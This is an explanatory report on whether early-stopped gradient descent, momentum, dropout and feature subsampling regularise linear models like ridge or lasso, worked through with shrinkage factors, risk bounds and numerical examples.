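# Do gradient descent, dropout and feature subsampling regularise like ridge or lasso?

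## What do ridge and lasso do to a model, and what is implicit regularisation?

Regularisation keeps a statistical model from fitting its training data as closely as it could, so that it predicts new data better. In regression the two standard forms are ridge, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard proposed in 1970, and the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Both add a penalty on large coefficients to the quantity that the fit minimises. Other common techniques, such as stopping gradient descent early, dropout and randomly subsampling features, limit overfitting without adding a penalty. Researchers often explain them as hidden forms of ridge or lasso. Trevor Hastie's *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes dropout and the feature subsampling in random forests as "rather closely aligned with ridge regression". Whether that is right depends on what ridge and lasso do to a model,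 and on what "aligned" means.

### Least squares and overfitting

A linear model predicts an outcome y as a weighted sum of d features, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d, where the weights w are the model's coefficients. Subtracting the average from every feature and from the outcome removes the need for a constant term. The n training samples form the data matrix X, with one row per sample and one column per feature. The least-squares solution is the set of coefficients that minimises the squared training error, which is the sum over the samples of (actual outcome − predicted outcome)².

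The goal of fitting a model is low risk, meaning a low expected squared error on a new sample from the same population as the training data. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) defines excess risk as this risk minus the risk of the best possible linear predictor. We can't compute the risk directly because the population is unknown, so fitting procedures use the training error instead. A model overfits when it is flexible enough to follow the noise in its training sample, and its predictions then change a great deal from one training set to the next.

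Suppose the outcomes follow a linear model plus noise of variance σ². *Sparsity, the Lasso, and Friends* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2017) shows that the excess risk of least squares is exactly σ²d/(n − d − 1) when the features follow a Gaussian distribution. With n = 100 samples and d = 10 features, that is 0.11σ². With 50 features it is about σ², and with 90 features it is 10σ². Once d exceeds n, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data equally well, and at least one feature has a positive coefficient in some of these sets and a negative one in others.

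*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) splits the expected prediction error into squared bias (the systematic part), variance (the part that changes with the training sample) and noise that no model can remove. Least squares has no bias if the linear model is correct, but its variance can be very large. Regularisation that pulls the coefficients towards zero adds some bias and removes some variance, so it lowers the expected error when the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

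### Ridge and lasso on orthonormal features

Ridge chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/n) × squared training error + λ × (w₁² + … + w_d²),

and the lasso those that minimise

(1/n) × squared training error + 2τ × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

λ and τ set the penalty's strength. The ridge solution has a closed form, (X'X + nλI)⁻¹X'y, where X' is the transpose of X and I is the identity matrix; the lasso generally has none. Publications scale λ differently, so its values need converting before they are compared. Hastie and Bandeira and colleagues leave out the 1/n, so λ = 1 here is λ = n in their formulas. Tibshirani and Wasserman also halve the squared error, which changes the constant again.

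The two penalties are easiest to compare on orthonormal features, meaning features that are uncorrelated and scaled so that X'X/n = I. The training error then separates into one term per coefficient. If b is the least-squares value of a coefficient, choosing w instead adds (w − b)² to the average squared training error, whatever the other coefficients are. For ridge, completing the square gives

(w − b)² + λw² = (1 + λ)(w − b/(1 + λ))² + a term without w,

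so the best choice is w = b/(1 + λ). Ridge divides every coefficient by the same number. For the lasso, take b positive and w at least zero:

(w − b)² + 2τw = (w − (b − τ))² + a term without w.

If b is positive, the best choice is b − τ or zero, whichever is larger. The rule for negative coefficients is symmetric. The lasso therefore moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount τ, stopping if it reaches zero. This is called soft thresholding.

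An example with three least-squares coefficients, 3, 1 and 0.2, illustrates the difference. The shrinkage factor in the table is the number by which a method multiplies a least-squares coefficient.

| Method | Coefficients | Shrinkage factors |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3, 1, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Lasso, τ = 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.83, 0.5, 0 |

Both methods happen to halve the middle coefficient. Ridge reduces the largest by 1.5, while the lasso reduces it by 0.5. Only the lasso removes the smallest, because its penalty keeps the same slope as a coefficient shrinks to zero. The ridge penalty λw² is almost flat near zero, so a small non-zero coefficient adds very little penalty.

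Whether shrinkage helps depends on its strength. Suppose the true coefficients are 3, 1 and 0.2, and each least-squares estimate has a random error of variance 1. Least squares then has an expected total squared error of 3. Ridge with λ = 0.3 lowers this to 2.31, but λ = 1 raises it to 3.26, because it reduces the total variance by 2.25 and adds 2.51 in squared bias, nearly all of it on the largest coefficient. In practice the true coefficients are unknown, so people usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model several times with each candidate λ, holding out a different part of the data each time, and keep the λ with the lowest average error on the held-out parts.

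The choice between the two penalties depends on what the true coefficients look like. Hastie notes that ridge corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the coefficients and the lasso to a Laplace prior, which has more mass near zero and wider tails. Ridge suits problems where many features each matter somewhat, and the lasso suits problems where a few features matter and the rest hardly do.

### Correlated features

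Real features are rarely orthonormal, and when they aren't, ridge doesn't shrink all coefficients by the same factor. The matrix X'X/n has d eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions in the space of coefficients. The eigenvalue s of each eigenvector is the variance of the data in that direction. If the least-squares solution has component b along an eigenvector, choosing a instead adds s(a − b)² to the average squared training error. Ridge minimises s(a − b)² + λa², and the same algebra as before gives a = b × s/(s + λ), where s/(s + λ) is ridge's shrinkage factor. With orthonormal features, every s equals 1 and the factor is again 1/(1 + λ).

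Ridge can increase an individual coefficient when features are correlated. For example, suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and their least-squares coefficients are 3 and 1. Both coefficients rise together along one eigenvector, which has s = 1.9, and one rises as the other falls along the second, which has s = 0.1. The coefficients are 2 + 1 and 2 − 1, so the common part is 2 and the contrast is 1. With λ = 0.1, ridge multiplies the common part by 0.95 and the contrast by 0.5. The larger coefficient falls from 3 to 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4, and the smaller one rises from 1 to 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4.

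Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, observed the same thing in 100 simulated points from the model y = 6x₁ + 3x₂, with correlations between the features of up to 0.90. He credits Jerome Friedman with the explanation that equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The lasso followed the same path at every correlation in that example, taking equal amounts off both coefficients. Ridge shrinks most in the directions in which the data vary least, and a small coefficient can lie mostly in a direction of high variance, so ridge does not always shrink small coefficients most.

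Shrinking low-variance directions more makes sense because least squares estimates them less precisely. The variance of the least-squares component along an eigenvector is σ²/(ns), so in the example it is 19 times larger for the contrast than for the common part. Bandeira and colleagues show that if the true coefficients are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and the same variance c² in every direction, ridge with λ = σ²/(nc²) gives the lowest possible expected squared error in each direction.

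The condition can fail, because the outcome may not depend mainly on the directions in which the features vary most. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) compares several methods on three data sets, with the ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation. One data set was synthetic, built so that the component with the twelfth-largest variance was the most important, and ridge shrank its coefficient almost to zero. Ridge did much the same to two components that seemed to matter in a data set on ash.

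### Degrees of freedom

Ridge keeps all its coefficients and makes them smaller, so counting coefficients is a poor measure of how complex a ridge model is. Degrees of freedom are a better one. They measure how strongly the fitted values follow the noise in the training outcomes. Ryan Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, gives the standard definition,

df = (1/σ²) × the sum over the n samples of Cov(fitted value, outcome),

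where the covariance is over repeated draws of the noise with the features held fixed. A procedure that ignores the outcomes scores 0 and one that simply copies them scores n. Least squares scores d. Ridge scores the sum of its shrinkage factors s/(s + λ), which is 1.5 in the three-coefficient example, although all three coefficients are still there. For the lasso the answer is the expected number of non-zero coefficients. *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that the number in a single fit is an unbiased estimate of it, so the lasso fit above, with its two surviving coefficients, counts as roughly 2.

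Degrees of freedom (df) determine the gap between training and test error. Summed over the samples, the expected squared error on fresh outcomes at the same feature values exceeds the expected squared training error by exactly 2σ² × df. This holds for any fitting procedure, provided the noise is uncorrelated and has constant variance σ², so we can use degrees of freedom to compare methods even if they have no λ.

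The lasso's result is somewhat surprising, because the lasso also uses the data to choose features, and that search should add degrees of freedom. It does in best subset selection, which finds the best-fitting subset of features and then runs plain least squares on it. In a simulation by Ryan Tibshirani with 20 samples and 10 features, a subset-selection fit that kept slightly fewer than 3 features on average used about 9 degrees of freedom. The lasso's search also adds degrees of freedom, but shrinking the coefficients it keeps offsets the increase.

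### Regularisation without a penalty

Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a term in the objective. This report considers three such procedures, which are gradient descent, dropout and feature subsampling.

Gradient descent is the basic algorithm for training models step by step. For a linear model, it typically starts with all coefficients at zero. At each step it computes the direction in which the training error falls fastest and moves the coefficients a short distance in that direction, proportional to the step size η. Early stopping means ending after t steps, before the training error reaches its minimum.

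Dropout is a technique for training neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple computing units. At each training step, it keeps each unit with probability q, independently of the other units and of earlier steps, switches off the rest, and scales up the ones it kept to compensate. The finished model normally uses all its units. One can also apply dropout to the input features of a linear model.

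Feature subsampling fits each model, or each step of a model, on m randomly chosen features out of d, and usually averages many such models. Its best-known use is in random forests, which average many decision trees. At each split in a tree, the algorithm considers only m randomly chosen features.

Hastie argues that random omission is linked to ridge because it makes features "share the predictive burden", as ridge does when it pulls the coefficients of correlated features together. He supports this with a calculation in linear regression for dropout, but offers only the analogy for random forests.

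### Four meanings of "behaves like ridge"

In the strictest sense, a procedure regularises like ridge if it gives the same coefficients as ridge for some value of λ. This is too easy to satisfy with orthonormal features, where any method that multiplies all the least-squares coefficients by one factor f between 0 and 1 matches ridge with λ = 1/f − 1. Correlated features are a harder test because a single λ has to reproduce a different factor in each direction.

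A method can fail that test and still shrink coefficients much as ridge does. Its factors then differ from s/(s + λ) but also rise from 0 towards 1 as s increases, so low-variance directions shrink most and coefficients do not usually become exactly zero. Suppose a method had factors of 0.9 and 0.6 in the two-feature example. Ridge would need λ = 0.21 to match the first and λ = 0.07 to match the second, so no ridge fit equals this one, but the pattern of shrinkage is clearly similar. The corresponding test for the lasso is whether a method subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient and sets those smaller than that amount to zero.

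One can also ignore the coefficients and compare prediction error up to a constant factor. Wu and colleagues say that one algorithm "dominates" another if, on every problem in a given class, its excess risk is at most a constant times the other's. Two methods are equivalent in this sense if each dominates the other. The constant may well be large, which would matter to a practitioner with one data set, but equivalence rules out a gap that keeps widening as the sample grows.

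In the loosest sense, probably the one most practitioners have in mind, a method regularises like ridge or lasso if changing its tuning parameter has the same effect as changing λ. Taking fewer steps t, lowering the keep probability q or using fewer features m should each act like a larger λ, raising the training error and lowering the degrees of freedom. But Kaufman and Rosset (2013), in *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom*, give simple cases of both ridge and lasso in which more regularisation increases the degrees of freedom. They also prove that this cannot happen within a class of methods that includes ridge with λ fixed in advance, where every factor s/(s + λ) falls as λ grows. The guarantee does not cover comparisons between two caps on the sum of squared coefficients, because the λ that corresponds to a given cap changes with the data.

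## Does gradient descent stopped early give the ridge solution?

In the strictest sense, early stopping matches ridge if, for every stopping time, some value of λ gives exactly the same coefficients. Papers disagree about whether it does. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) describes early stopping as "theoretically equivalent to kernel ridge regression", which is ridge on a large set of features computed from the inputs. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) notes that early stopping and ridge "generally give different predictors". For linear least squares, both methods have an exact formula, so we can answer the question with algebra.

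### The shrinkage factor

It is easiest to follow gradient descent along one eigenvector of X'X/n at a time. As in the ridge calculation, a component a adds s(a − b)² to the average squared training error, where b is the least-squares component and s the eigenvalue. The usual convention is to minimise half of that average, so the slope is s(a − b), and a step of size η moves a to

a + ηs(b − a).

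Each step covers a fraction ηs of the remaining distance to b and leaves a fraction 1 − ηs. Starting from zero, the distance left after t steps is b(1 − ηs)^t, so the component is

b × (1 − (1 − ηs)^t).

The shrinkage factor of gradient descent is therefore 1 − (1 − ηs)^t. It rises from 0 towards 1 as t grows, if η is below 1/s for the largest eigenvalue s. When ηs is small, the factor is close to 1 − exp(−ηts). For a given s, it then depends almost entirely on the product ηt, so 100 steps of size 0.01 do about the same as 10 steps of size 0.1. The exponential formula is exact in the limit of ever smaller steps, which is called gradient flow.

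Ridge's factor is s/(s + λ). For small s, it is roughly s/λ and gradient descent's is roughly ηts, so the natural match is λ = 1/(ηt). Both factors then depend only on s/λ = ηts.

| s/λ | Gradient descent, 1 − exp(−ηts) | Ridge, s/(s + λ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 1.10 |

Gradient descent always shrinks less than ridge here, because exp(x) is never smaller than 1 + x. The ratio of the gradient descent component to the ridge component peaks at 1.2985, near s/λ = 1.8. This limit holds only for small steps. A single step with ηs = 1 reaches the least-squares component exactly, while ridge with the matching λ gives half of it.

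The two methods differ by more than this ratio in how much they leave unfitted. At s/λ = 10, ridge leaves 9% of the least-squares component unfitted, and gradient descent leaves 0.005%. Ridge's factor reaches 0.99 at s/λ = 99, and gradient descent's reaches it at 4.6.

The factors are equal at a given s when exp(ηts) = 1 + s/λ. The left side is strictly convex in s and the right side is a straight line, so they meet at most twice, and one of those points is s = 0. Whatever the value of λ, a stopping time can therefore match ridge at one positive eigenvalue but not at two different ones. Early stopping gives the ridge solution exactly only if all the non-zero eigenvalues are equal.

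### The running example

When the features are orthonormal, every s is 1 and gradient descent stopped early matches ridge exactly for some λ. For example, if the least-squares coefficients are 3, 1 and 0.2, ten steps of size 0.1 multiply them by 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, giving 1.95, 0.65 and 0.13. Ridge with λ = 0.54 gives the same coefficients, but ridge with λ = 1/(ηt) = 1 shrinks them further, to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.1.

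Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge give different results on the two correlated features from the previous section, with a common part of 2 (s = 1.9) and a contrast of 1 (s = 0.1). After 100 steps of size η = 0.1, 1/(ηt) is 0.1.

| Method | Common part | Contrast | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2 | 1 | 3, 1 |
| Gradient descent, 100 steps | 2.00 | 0.63 | 2.63, 1.37 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.50 | 2.40, 1.40 |
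| Ridge, λ = 0.058 | 1.94 | 0.63 | 2.57, 1.31 |

Ridge with λ = 0.058 gives the same contrast as gradient descent but shrinks the common part by 3%. A λ small enough to leave the common part essentially unchanged would barely shrink the contrast either. Gradient descent still resembles ridge, since both pull the coefficients together and raise the smaller one above its least-squares value.

### Where the two paths end

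Ridge with a very large λ and gradient descent at step zero both give coefficients of zero. As λ falls to zero and the number of steps grows, both also approach the same least-squares solution, even when there are more features than samples and least squares has many solutions.

Suppose a linear model without a constant term has two features and one training sample, with feature values (2, 1) and outcome 5. Any coefficients with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit it exactly. The gradient of the squared error is always a weighted sum of the training samples, so gradient descent from zero can only reach multiples of (2, 1) and ends at (2, 1). Every other exact fit equals (2, 1) plus a multiple of (1, −2), which is perpendicular to (2, 1), so by Pythagoras its sum of squared coefficients is larger. That sum is 5 for (2, 1), 6.25 for (2.5, 0) and 10 for (1, 3).

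The argument works for any number of samples and features. Gradient descent from zero never moves in a direction where the training data have no variance. Of the solutions that fit every training outcome exactly, it converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Ridge's solution also has no component in those directions, because it is a weighted sum of the training samples. In the example it is (2, 1) × 5/(5 + λ), which tends to gradient descent's limit as λ goes to 0.

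Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, show that gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution plus the part of its starting point that is perpendicular to all the training samples. In the example, gradient descent started at (1, −2) ends at (3, −1), which fits the training sample equally well. For a new sample with feature values (0, 1), this solution predicts −1, while the minimum-norm solution predicts 1.

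### What the difference costs

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turned the comparison of factors into a comparison of errors. They assume that the outcomes follow a linear model with uncorrelated noise of variance σ², and they put no conditions on the features. A method with shrinkage factor f has expected squared error along one eigenvector of

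(1 − f)² × (true component)² + f² × σ²/(ns),

where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. Under the 1/(ηt) calibration, gradient flow has the larger f, so its bias is never greater than ridge's. Its f is at most 1.2985 times ridge's, so its variance is at most 1.2985² = 1.6862 times as large. Adding up the eigenvectors gives their main theorem: at every stopping time, and for any true coefficients, the expected squared error of gradient flow's coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

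The bound limits how much worse gradient flow can be than ridge, and gradient descent is sometimes better. In the three-coefficient example, with noise variance 1 on each least-squares estimate, ten steps of size 0.1 have an expected total squared error of 2.49, against 3.26 for ridge with λ = 1. Fourteen steps reduce this to 2.31, the same as ridge with λ = 0.3, which is close to the best λ here.

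The same theorem covers prediction error at the training samples' own feature values. For new samples, Ali and colleagues prove the 1.69 bound only on average over true coefficients drawn from an isotropic prior, under which the coefficients have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation with one another. They need the prior because the eigenvectors of the training features are generally not eigenvectors of the population covariance. On new data, errors along two eigenvectors can cancel or reinforce each other, so having less bias in every direction does not guarantee less bias overall. Averaging over the prior removes these cross terms. Ali and colleagues say it is unclear to them whether the bound holds for every fixed set of coefficients. Later risk comparisons drop the prior.

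An isotropic prior also favours ridge. The result of Bandeira and colleagues implies that ridge with the right λ is then optimal, so no stopping time can do better. Ali and colleagues show that the best stopping time has at most 1.2147 times the risk of the best λ. Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, lower this to 1.0786 by setting ηt to a better multiple of 1/λ than 1. Stark and Steinberger show that, under the same prior, gradient descent on least squares still has strictly higher error than the best ridge fit if the training data have at least two different positive eigenvalues and the corresponding directions matter for new samples. They propose running gradient descent on the ridge objective instead. With the best λ and a small enough step size, the error then falls at every step, so stopping early gains nothing. Their results can fail if the true coefficients line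 up with the direction in which the training data vary most, which an isotropic prior makes unlikely.

In simulations, the gap can be much smaller than the bounds. Ali and colleagues simulated 500 samples with 1,000 uncorrelated Gaussian features. Under the 1/(ηt) calibration, gradient flow's risk was at most 1.22 times ridge's along the whole path, and at the best settings the ratio was 1.0036. When they instead paired each stopping time with the λ that gave coefficients of the same norm, the ratio never exceeded 1.005. They had no theoretical explanation for this closer match. The match suggests that much of the 1.69 bound comes from the choice of calibration, just as the discrepancy in the three-coefficient example disappears with a different λ.

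### An exact match with one penalty per eigenvector

Early stopping does solve a penalised problem exactly if each eigenvector may have its own penalty. Setting s/(s + λₛ) equal to gradient descent's factor and solving for λₛ gives

λₛ = s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1).

Ali and colleagues prove that t steps of gradient descent from zero solve a generalised ridge problem, which minimises the average squared training error plus the sum, over eigenvectors, of λₛ times the squared component of the coefficients along each. For directions of low variance, λₛ is close to 1/(ηt), which explains the calibration. For directions of high variance, it falls towards zero exponentially as t grows. After the 100 steps in the correlated example, the penalty is 0.058 on the contrast and about a billionth on the common part.

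These penalties can be read as Gaussian priors. Ridge's prior has the same variance in every direction, while gradient flow's has variance σ²/(nλₛ), which grows quickly with s. Early stopping therefore makes most sense when the outcome depends mainly on the directions in which the features vary most, and it relies on that assumption more heavily than ridge does.

The equivalence is exact, but it is weak evidence that early stopping is ridge, because any method that multiplies each component by a factor f between 0 and 1 solves a generalised ridge problem with λₛ = s(1 − f)/f. The penalties also depend on the eigenvectors of the training features, so we can't write them down before seeing the data, as we can the ordinary ridge penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients.

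Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, extend the result to step sizes that change during training. The power (1 − ηs)^t becomes a product of one term per step, and the rest of the algebra is unchanged. They also point out that large steps can produce negative penalties, which reward larger components. For example, one step with ηs = 1.5 overshoots and gives a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to λₛ = −s/3.

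Suppose we fit ridge, fit it again to the residuals, add the two fits and carry on for k rounds. Each round leaves a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the remaining distance, so the factor after k rounds is 1 − (λ/(s + λ))^k. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) notes that increasing k while raising λ in proportion gives gradient flow in the limit. Gradient flow therefore behaves like a long series of heavily penalised ridge fits to successive residuals. For a direction where ηts = 3, one round gives ridge's 0.75, two rounds give 0.84, ten give 0.93 and the limit is 0.95.

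Ridge is also equivalent to gradient flow averaged over random stopping times. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, shows that if gradient flow restarts from zero at random moments, at a constant rate λ, the long-run average of its coefficients is exactly the ridge solution. The time since the last restart is exponentially distributed with mean 1/λ. When s = λ = 0.1, stopping at exactly time 10 gives a factor of 0.63, but averaging over exponential times with mean 10 gives 0.5, because short runs lower the average more than long runs raise it. Jolakoski also proves that no other distribution of gaps between restarts reproduces ridge at every eigenvalue.

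### Momentum

Most training in practice uses momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. The two classical versions are Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method and Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method. With momentum, the ridge penalty λ that matches stopping at time t falls roughly as 1/t² instead of 1/t.

Pagliana and Rosasco (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces*, bound the excess risk after t steps on n samples. The bound is proportional to 1/t + t/n for plain gradient descent and 1/t² + t²/n for the accelerated methods, where the first term is bias and the second is variance. Momentum therefore reduces bias faster but also raises variance faster. The best stopping time is of order √n without momentum and n^(1/4) with it, or roughly 100 steps versus 10 for 10,000 samples, up to constants. Both reach an excess risk of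 order 1/√n, so in these bounds momentum saves computation without improving accuracy.

Momentum also breaks the smooth pattern of shrinkage. Sheng and Ali derive the shrinkage factor for Nesterov's method with very small steps. It contains a Bessel function, which oscillates with slowly falling amplitude, so the factor repeatedly rises above 1 and falls back below it. It first peaks at about 1.13, which makes that component about 13% larger than in the least-squares solution. *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (Kim, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes Nesterov momentum from its class of methods whose factors stay between 0 and 1 and rise with s. That class includes both ridge and plain gradient descent.

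According to Sheng and Ali, Nesterov's method stopped at the best time has at most 1.60 times the risk of the best ridge fit under an isotropic prior. But no constant bounds the ratio of their risks along the whole path, as 1.69 does for plain gradient flow, because the squared bias of Nesterov's method falls more slowly than ridge's in high-variance directions. In their simulations, the risk went up and down during training, especially when the eigenvalues decayed quickly, so a rule that stops at the first rise in validation error could stop at the wrong time.

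Heavier damping removes the oscillation. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues set λ = 2/t², where t is now continuous training time, and obtain a bound of 1.54 along the whole path and 1.035 at the best settings. Their simulations set the damping separately for each eigenvector, just above the level at which oscillation stops. Ordinary momentum uses one damping value for all directions, so these constants do not directly apply to it.

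### Why no features drop out

Plain gradient descent on a linear model does not behave like the lasso for any choice of η and t. In the three-coefficient example, the lasso with τ = 0.5 gives 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Gradient descent multiplies all three coefficients by the same number, so they stay in the ratio 15 to 5 to 1. With η = 0.1, the smallest is 0.02 after one step and 0.13 after ten.

The factor for each feature depends on the feature's variance, not on its coefficient. Gradient descent slowly fits a feature that varies little, even if its least-squares coefficient is large, and quickly fits a feature that varies a lot, even if it is irrelevant.

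Correlated features don't change the conclusion. After a fixed number of steps, every gradient-descent coefficient is a linear function of the training outcomes. The lasso sets a coefficient to zero for a whole range of outcomes. With orthonormal features, these are the outcomes for which the coefficient's least-squares value is within τ of zero. A linear function can't be zero throughout such a range unless it is zero everywhere, so a gradient-descent coefficient can pass through zero as the outcomes change but generally doesn't stay there.

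The lasso and gradient descent also end at different solutions. For the single sample with feature values (2, 1) and outcome 5, the lasso tends to (2.5, 0) as τ goes to 0, because that exact fit has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, 2.5. Gradient descent tends to (2, 1), which keeps both features and has a sum of 3. All of this assumes that training adjusts the coefficients directly. If each coefficient is a product of separately trained numbers, gradient descent can favour sparse solutions.

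## Does early stopping predict as well as ridge?

Early stopping and ridge usually give different coefficients, but they could still predict equally well. Ali and colleagues could bound gradient flow's risk on new samples at 1.69 times ridge's only under an isotropic prior. Wu and colleagues remove that restriction and prove that gradient descent, stopped at a suitable time, has at most a constant times the excess risk of ridge. Even with the best λ, ridge can have a higher excess risk than early-stopped gradient descent by a factor that grows as a power of n.

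### A bound for any sizes of the true coefficients

The theorem covers linear problems that meet four conditions:

- The outcomes follow a linear model plus noise with mean zero and variance σ².
- Along the eigenvectors of the population covariance, the features are independent and have light tails. Gaussian features always qualify.
- The true predictor's own variance is at most bσ² for a fixed b, which bounds the signal-to-noise ratio.
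- The comparison averages over true coefficients whose components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, for example because their signs are random. Their sizes can be anything, unlike under an isotropic prior.

Under these conditions, for every n and every λ ≥ 0, there is a stopping time at which the expected excess risk of gradient descent is at most c times that of ridge. This holds for all but an exponentially small share of training sets. The constant c can be larger than 1.69, and it depends on b and on the tails of the features, but not on n, d or the eigenvalues.

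The proof compares two formulas. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the variances of the features along the population eigenvectors, and wᵢ the true component along each. Up to constants, the excess risk of ridge is

λ̃² × (sum of wᵢ²/sᵢ over strong directions) + (sum of sᵢwᵢ² over weak directions) + σ²D/n.

Here λ̃ is an effective penalty, λ plus 1/n times the total variance of the weak directions. Strong directions have variance above roughly λ̃. The formula's three parts are the bias in the strong directions, the signal that ridge misses in the weak ones, and the variance of the estimate. D is the effective number of fitted directions, similar to degrees of freedom.

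Wu and colleagues show that the same formula, with 1/(ηt) in place of λ, is an upper bound on gradient descent's excess risk. Stopping at t = 1/(ηλ) is therefore enough to match ridge up to a constant factor, except when D is a sizeable fraction of n. In that case, taking no steps is enough, because predicting zero has an excess risk of at most bσ² and ridge's variance alone is already a fixed fraction of σ².

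### Saturation

The formula is accurate for ridge but can be far too pessimistic for gradient descent. A direction with variance s and true component w adds sw² × (unfitted share)² to the bias. Ridge leaves a share λ/(s + λ) unfitted, and gradient descent leaves about exp(−ηts). For s = w = 1, the bias is therefore (λ/(1 + λ))² for ridge and about exp(−2ηt) for gradient descent.

| λ = 1/(ηt) | Ridge | Gradient descent |
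|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 | 0.0083 | 0.000000002 |

Ridge's bias in a strong direction falls only as λ², and lowering λ to reduce it lets in more noise from the weak directions. Gradient descent can fit the strong directions almost perfectly while barely fitting the weak ones. This advantage matters when the strong directions carry nearly all the signal, because an ideal method would then leave the weak ones alone. Ridge stops benefiting once the signal is concentrated beyond a certain point, an effect statisticians call saturation.

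Li, Zhang and Lin (2024), in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved this limit, which had been conjectured for decades. Their lower bound applies to every sufficiently smooth non-zero target function, not just to a worst case. They also ran simulations with inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, sine waves as targets and noise of standard deviation 0.2. The kernel's eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/i², so the theory predicts that ridge's error can fall no faster than n^(−0.8). They tried several rules for how λ should shrink with n, and ridge's fastest measured rates across four targets had exponents between 0.76 and 0.80. With λ set for a smoother target, ridge's exponents dropped to about 0.5, while gradient flow with t = 1/λ reached 0.84 to 0.90.

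*On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) proves that ridge also saturates when the dimension grows with the sample size, though only at certain growth rates, and that gradient flow does not. *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) compares the largest error at any input, rather than the average, and again finds that gradient flow has a smaller error than ridge on a very smooth target.

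### How large the gap is

Wu and colleagues measure the gap on a class of problems with two parameters. The spectrum exponent a > 1 describes how quickly the variances fall, with sᵢ at most a constant times i^(−a). The smoothness r ≥ 0 limits the signal in low-variance directions by requiring the sum of sᵢwᵢ²/sᵢ^(2r) to stay below a constant. A larger r allows less signal in those directions.

No method can guarantee a rate faster than n^(−2ar/(1+2ar)) over the whole class. Gradient descent achieves this rate for every r, but ridge achieves it only up to r = 1. For larger r, ridge's rate stays at n^(−2a/(1+2a)).

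When a = 2 and r = 2, about λ^(−1/2) directions have variance above λ, so the variance of either method is about λ^(−1/2)/n. Ridge's bias is about λ². The sum λ² + λ^(−1/2)/n is smallest when λ is about n^(−2/5), which gives a risk of about n^(−4/5). For gradient descent, λ stands for 1/(ηt). The strong directions contribute almost no bias, and the weak ones contribute at most λ^(2r) = λ⁴. Balancing λ⁴ against λ^(−1/2)/n gives λ = n^(−2/9) and a risk of about n^(−8/9).

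With 10,000 samples, and ignoring constants, ridge would use λ = 0.025 and fit about six directions, while gradient descent would stop at 1/(ηt) = 0.13 and fit about three. Ridge fits the extra directions only because fitting the strongest ones accurately requires a small λ.

The ratio of the two risks is n^(4/45), which is 2.3 for 10,000 samples and 3.4 for a million. It reaches 10 only at about 180 billion samples. This polynomial growth is slow enough that the constants the theory leaves out could easily outweigh it at ordinary sample sizes. The ratio is larger for more concentrated signals, up to n^(1/5) when a = 2.

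### One pass over the data

Most large models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from one sample, or a few, at a time. The one-pass version uses each sample in only one step, so it takes at most n steps. It has no stopping time to tune, so the step size controls the amount of regularisation.

One-pass descent also removes bias in strong directions exponentially fast, so it does not saturate. But its step size can't be much larger than the inverse of the total feature variance, so with n steps it barely learns directions with a variance below about 1/n. It therefore predicts less well when these directions carry much of the signal. For a = 2, the rates are as follows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

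| Smoothness | Ridge | One-pass stochastic descent | Early-stopped gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/8 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/3) |
| r = 1 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−4/5) | n^(−4/5) |
| r = 2 | n^(−4/5) | n^(−8/9) | n^(−8/9) |

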